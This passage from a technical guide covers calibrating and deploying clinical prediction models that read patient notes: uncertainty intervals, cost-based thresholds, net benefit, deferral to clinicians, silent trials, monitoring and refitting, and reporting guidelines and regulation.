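Drawing patients is better than drawing notes, because five notes about one patient carry less information than five notes about different people. To test whether scaling helped, developers should calculate the change in each measure within each draw. Separate intervals for the results before and after scaling can overlap widely even when scaling improved the result in almost every draw. The intervals will be too narrow if $T$ stays fixed, so a fuller version also draws from the calibration set and refits $T$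 each time.

Bootstrap confidence intervals work poorly for expected calibration error (ECE). Because ECE cannot fall below zero, noise raises it, and resampling adds noise. Even a perfectly calibrated model therefore gets an interval above zero. The calibration intercept and slope don't have this problem.

Developers should report these results before and after scaling:

| Result | What it adds |
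|---|---|
| Reliability diagram of predicted risk, with the number of patients in each bin | Where the errors are, and which bins have too few patients to judge |
| ECE, with the estimator and number of bins | A single figure to compare with other studies |
| Brier score and NLL, beside those of a base-rate forecast | Whether the probabilities are better than giving everyone the same risk |
| Calibration intercept and slope | Whether the risks need a shift, a new temperature or both |
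| AUROC | Whether the model ranks patients well enough to be useful |
| All of these by site and patient group, with event counts | Errors that cancel in the total |

Teams that report a calibration intercept should state whether they fixed the slope at 1 when estimating it. If they did, the intercept measures the overall shift in log-odds. If they estimated the slope and intercept together, the intercept measures the shift only for patients with a predicted risk of 50%, and there may be no such patients when the outcome is rare.

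### Choose the threshold from costs

Section one's treatment rule applies to any action. With $C_{FP}$ as the cost of acting on a patient who did not need it and $C_{FN}$ as the cost of missing one who did, the hospital should act when

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

If a missed case is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05.

A missed case should be weighted by only the harm that acting would have prevented. Suppose a readmission is 19 times as bad as a follow-up call, but the call prevents only a quarter of readmissions. A missed case then counts as much as 4.75 calls, and the threshold rises from 0.05 to 1/5.75, or about 0.17. Riley and colleagues advise developers to settle thresholds with clinical experts and patient groups, who may weigh these harms differently.

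Net benefit measures how well a model does at a threshold $t$. It counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, weighted by their relative cost:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The live trial of NYUTron can serve as an example. Its threshold of 0.07 would be right if a missed readmission cost about 13 times as much as an unnecessary follow-up, so each false positive counts for 0.075 of a true positive. With the counts from section one's table, the net benefits are:

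| Policy | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Follow up nobody | 0 |
| Follow up everybody | 45 |
| Follow up the patients NYUTron flagged | 65 |

Compared with following up every patient, using the model is worth as much as finding 20 more patients per 1,000 who will be readmitted, with no extra false alarms. But if a missed readmission were only three times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, the same flags would have a negative net benefit, so following up nobody would be better.

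People disagree about how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm, so developers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, a method called decision curve analysis. The model should have a higher net benefit than both treating every patient and treating none, at every threshold that clinicians consider reasonable.

### Decide which notes go to a clinician

Many hospitals will want software to handle the clear cases and a clinician to handle the rest. A risk-coverage curve shows how the software's error rate on the notes it handles (risk) changes as it handles a larger share of all notes (coverage), starting with those on which it is most confident.

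Suppose two models each label 1,000 notes and make 95 errors. Model A has a confidence of 0.99 on 500 notes, 0.90 on 300 and 0.70 on 200. Model B has a confidence of 0.905 on every note. Both are perfectly calibrated:

| Coverage | Errors by A | Error rate of A | Error rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 35 | 4.4% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 95 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Deferral does not help Model B because its confidence scores do not identify the doubtful notes. The deferral curve depends only on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and changing the temperature cannot alter that ranking in a two-class task.

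Calibration matters when the hospital picks a point on the curve. Suppose Model A has two classes and needed a temperature of 2 to reach the confidences above. Without scaling, those confidences would have been 0.9999, 0.988 and 0.845. If the hospital accepted every answer with confidence above 0.95, the unscaled model would handle 800 notes, and the hospital would expect about 4 errors but get 35. With the scaled model, the same rule would accept 500 notes, and the hospital would expect 5 errors and get 5.

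The area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, sums up the curve in one number. Wang and colleagues report it for CURA, with lower values being better. For death within seven days, it fell from 0.008 for their baseline to 0.002. A model that labelled every patient a survivor, in random order, would have a flat curve at the event rate of 0.0088, so the baseline's confidence was almost no help in choosing whom to review. For an intensive care stay of more than a day, CURA's area was 0.040, worse than the 0.025 that a constant "no" would get. (These comparisons assume that Wang and colleagues calculated the curve from ordinary classification errors.)

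Confidence can also be the wrong basis for deferral when the action threshold is low. At a threshold of 0.05, a patient with a predicted risk of 0.06 is a borderline case, but the model's confidence in "no event" is 0.94, so software that defers only low-confidence answers would not send the case to a clinician. It is better to send clinicians the notes of patients whose predicted risks are close to the threshold, for instance between 0.03 and 0.10. The hospital can set the width of this band according to how many notes its staff can review, then check how many events the software misses outside it.

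### Run the model silently

In a silent trial, the software processes live notes and stores its predictions without showing them to clinicians. This can uncover problems that tests on old data would miss, such as a new note template or a server that sends the model unfinished notes. Clinicians can't act on the predictions, so the model doesn't affect outcomes, and its alerts can't be the cause of any gap between predicted and actual risk.

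The trial should last until it has enough events. At a hospital with 20 discharges a day and a readmission rate of 11%, reaching 210 readmissions would take about 95 days, plus 30 more to learn the outcomes of the last patients. The hospital should keep the model, temperature and threshold fixed throughout, because results from before a change would not describe the system it is about to launch.

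### Monitor it and decide in advance when to refit

After launch, the simplest check is to compare the number of events each month with the sum of the predicted risks. The hospital in the example would expect about 66 readmissions a month, and chance alone could produce a count anywhere from about 51 to 81. If the hospital investigated every month outside that range, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Waiting for two such months in a row, both too high or both too low, reduces this to under 2% but delays the response to a real change.

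Outcomes take time to arrive, so the hospital should also track figures that need no labels, such as the average predicted risk, the share of patients flagged and the length of the notes. A sudden jump in these often means the software or the notes have changed.

The right response depends on which measure has moved:

| Change in recent notes | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Events differ from the predicted number, slope still near 1 | Shift the log-odds by a constant |
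| Slope clearly above or below 1 | Refit $T$, and a shift if the totals also differ |
| AUROC has fallen | Look for a change in the notes or patients, and consider retraining |
| Calibration has changed for only one group | Fit a correction for that group or stop using the model on it |

If no shift is needed, the new temperature is the current one divided by the calibration slope measured on the scaled risks. With a current temperature of 1.5 and a slope of 0.8, the new temperature is 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9. The hospital should fit the new temperature on recent notes, test it on other notes and review the threshold.

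For outcomes that clinicians can influence, the hospital first has to consider whether the alerts caused the change. If follow-up calls have cut readmissions, as in section eight's example, refitting could undo the benefit.

### What guidelines and regulators say

None of the main guidelines sets a maximum ECE, and most of what they contain is advice.

TRIPOD+AI has the most to say about calibration. Collins and colleagues list it among the performance measures that authors may use, and ask authors to specify every measure and plot. They also ask for:

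- any recalibration, including after methods for handling class imbalance;
- the reasons for any classification threshold;
- results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.

The checklist covers what authors should report. Collins and colleagues state that it does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model, so a study could follow it fully and still report poor calibration.

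Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, extended TRIPOD+AI to language models. For classification and outcome prediction, they ask authors to explain how they determined probabilities and thresholds, but their checklist does not mention calibration by name. They describe large language models as systems that predict the next word, which would exclude encoders, yet one of their examples is the study of NYUTron, an encoder. Developers of a fine-tuned classifier can use TRIPOD-LLM to describe the model and its training text, and TRIPOD+AI to report its probabilities.

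The FDA draft is not binding either. It suggests performance measures for a device's labelling, including AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, all with confidence intervals, but calibration is not among its examples. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finalising the draft was one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

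Refitting a temperature can be subject to regulatory requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a company that changes a device with premarket approval, the FDA's route for the highest-risk devices, generally has to file a supplement. It doesn't have to if the change follows a predetermined change control plan and the device remains safe and effective. The plan could presumably specify when the company will refit $T$, on which data and with what tests. The FDA's guidance on what to include in a plan, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final but non-binding.

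As adopted in 2024, Article 15 of the European Union's legally binding AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include much medical software, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Developers must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The article does not specifically require them to report calibration, so they could meet the duty to declare accuracy with metrics that do not assess the model's predicted probabilities.
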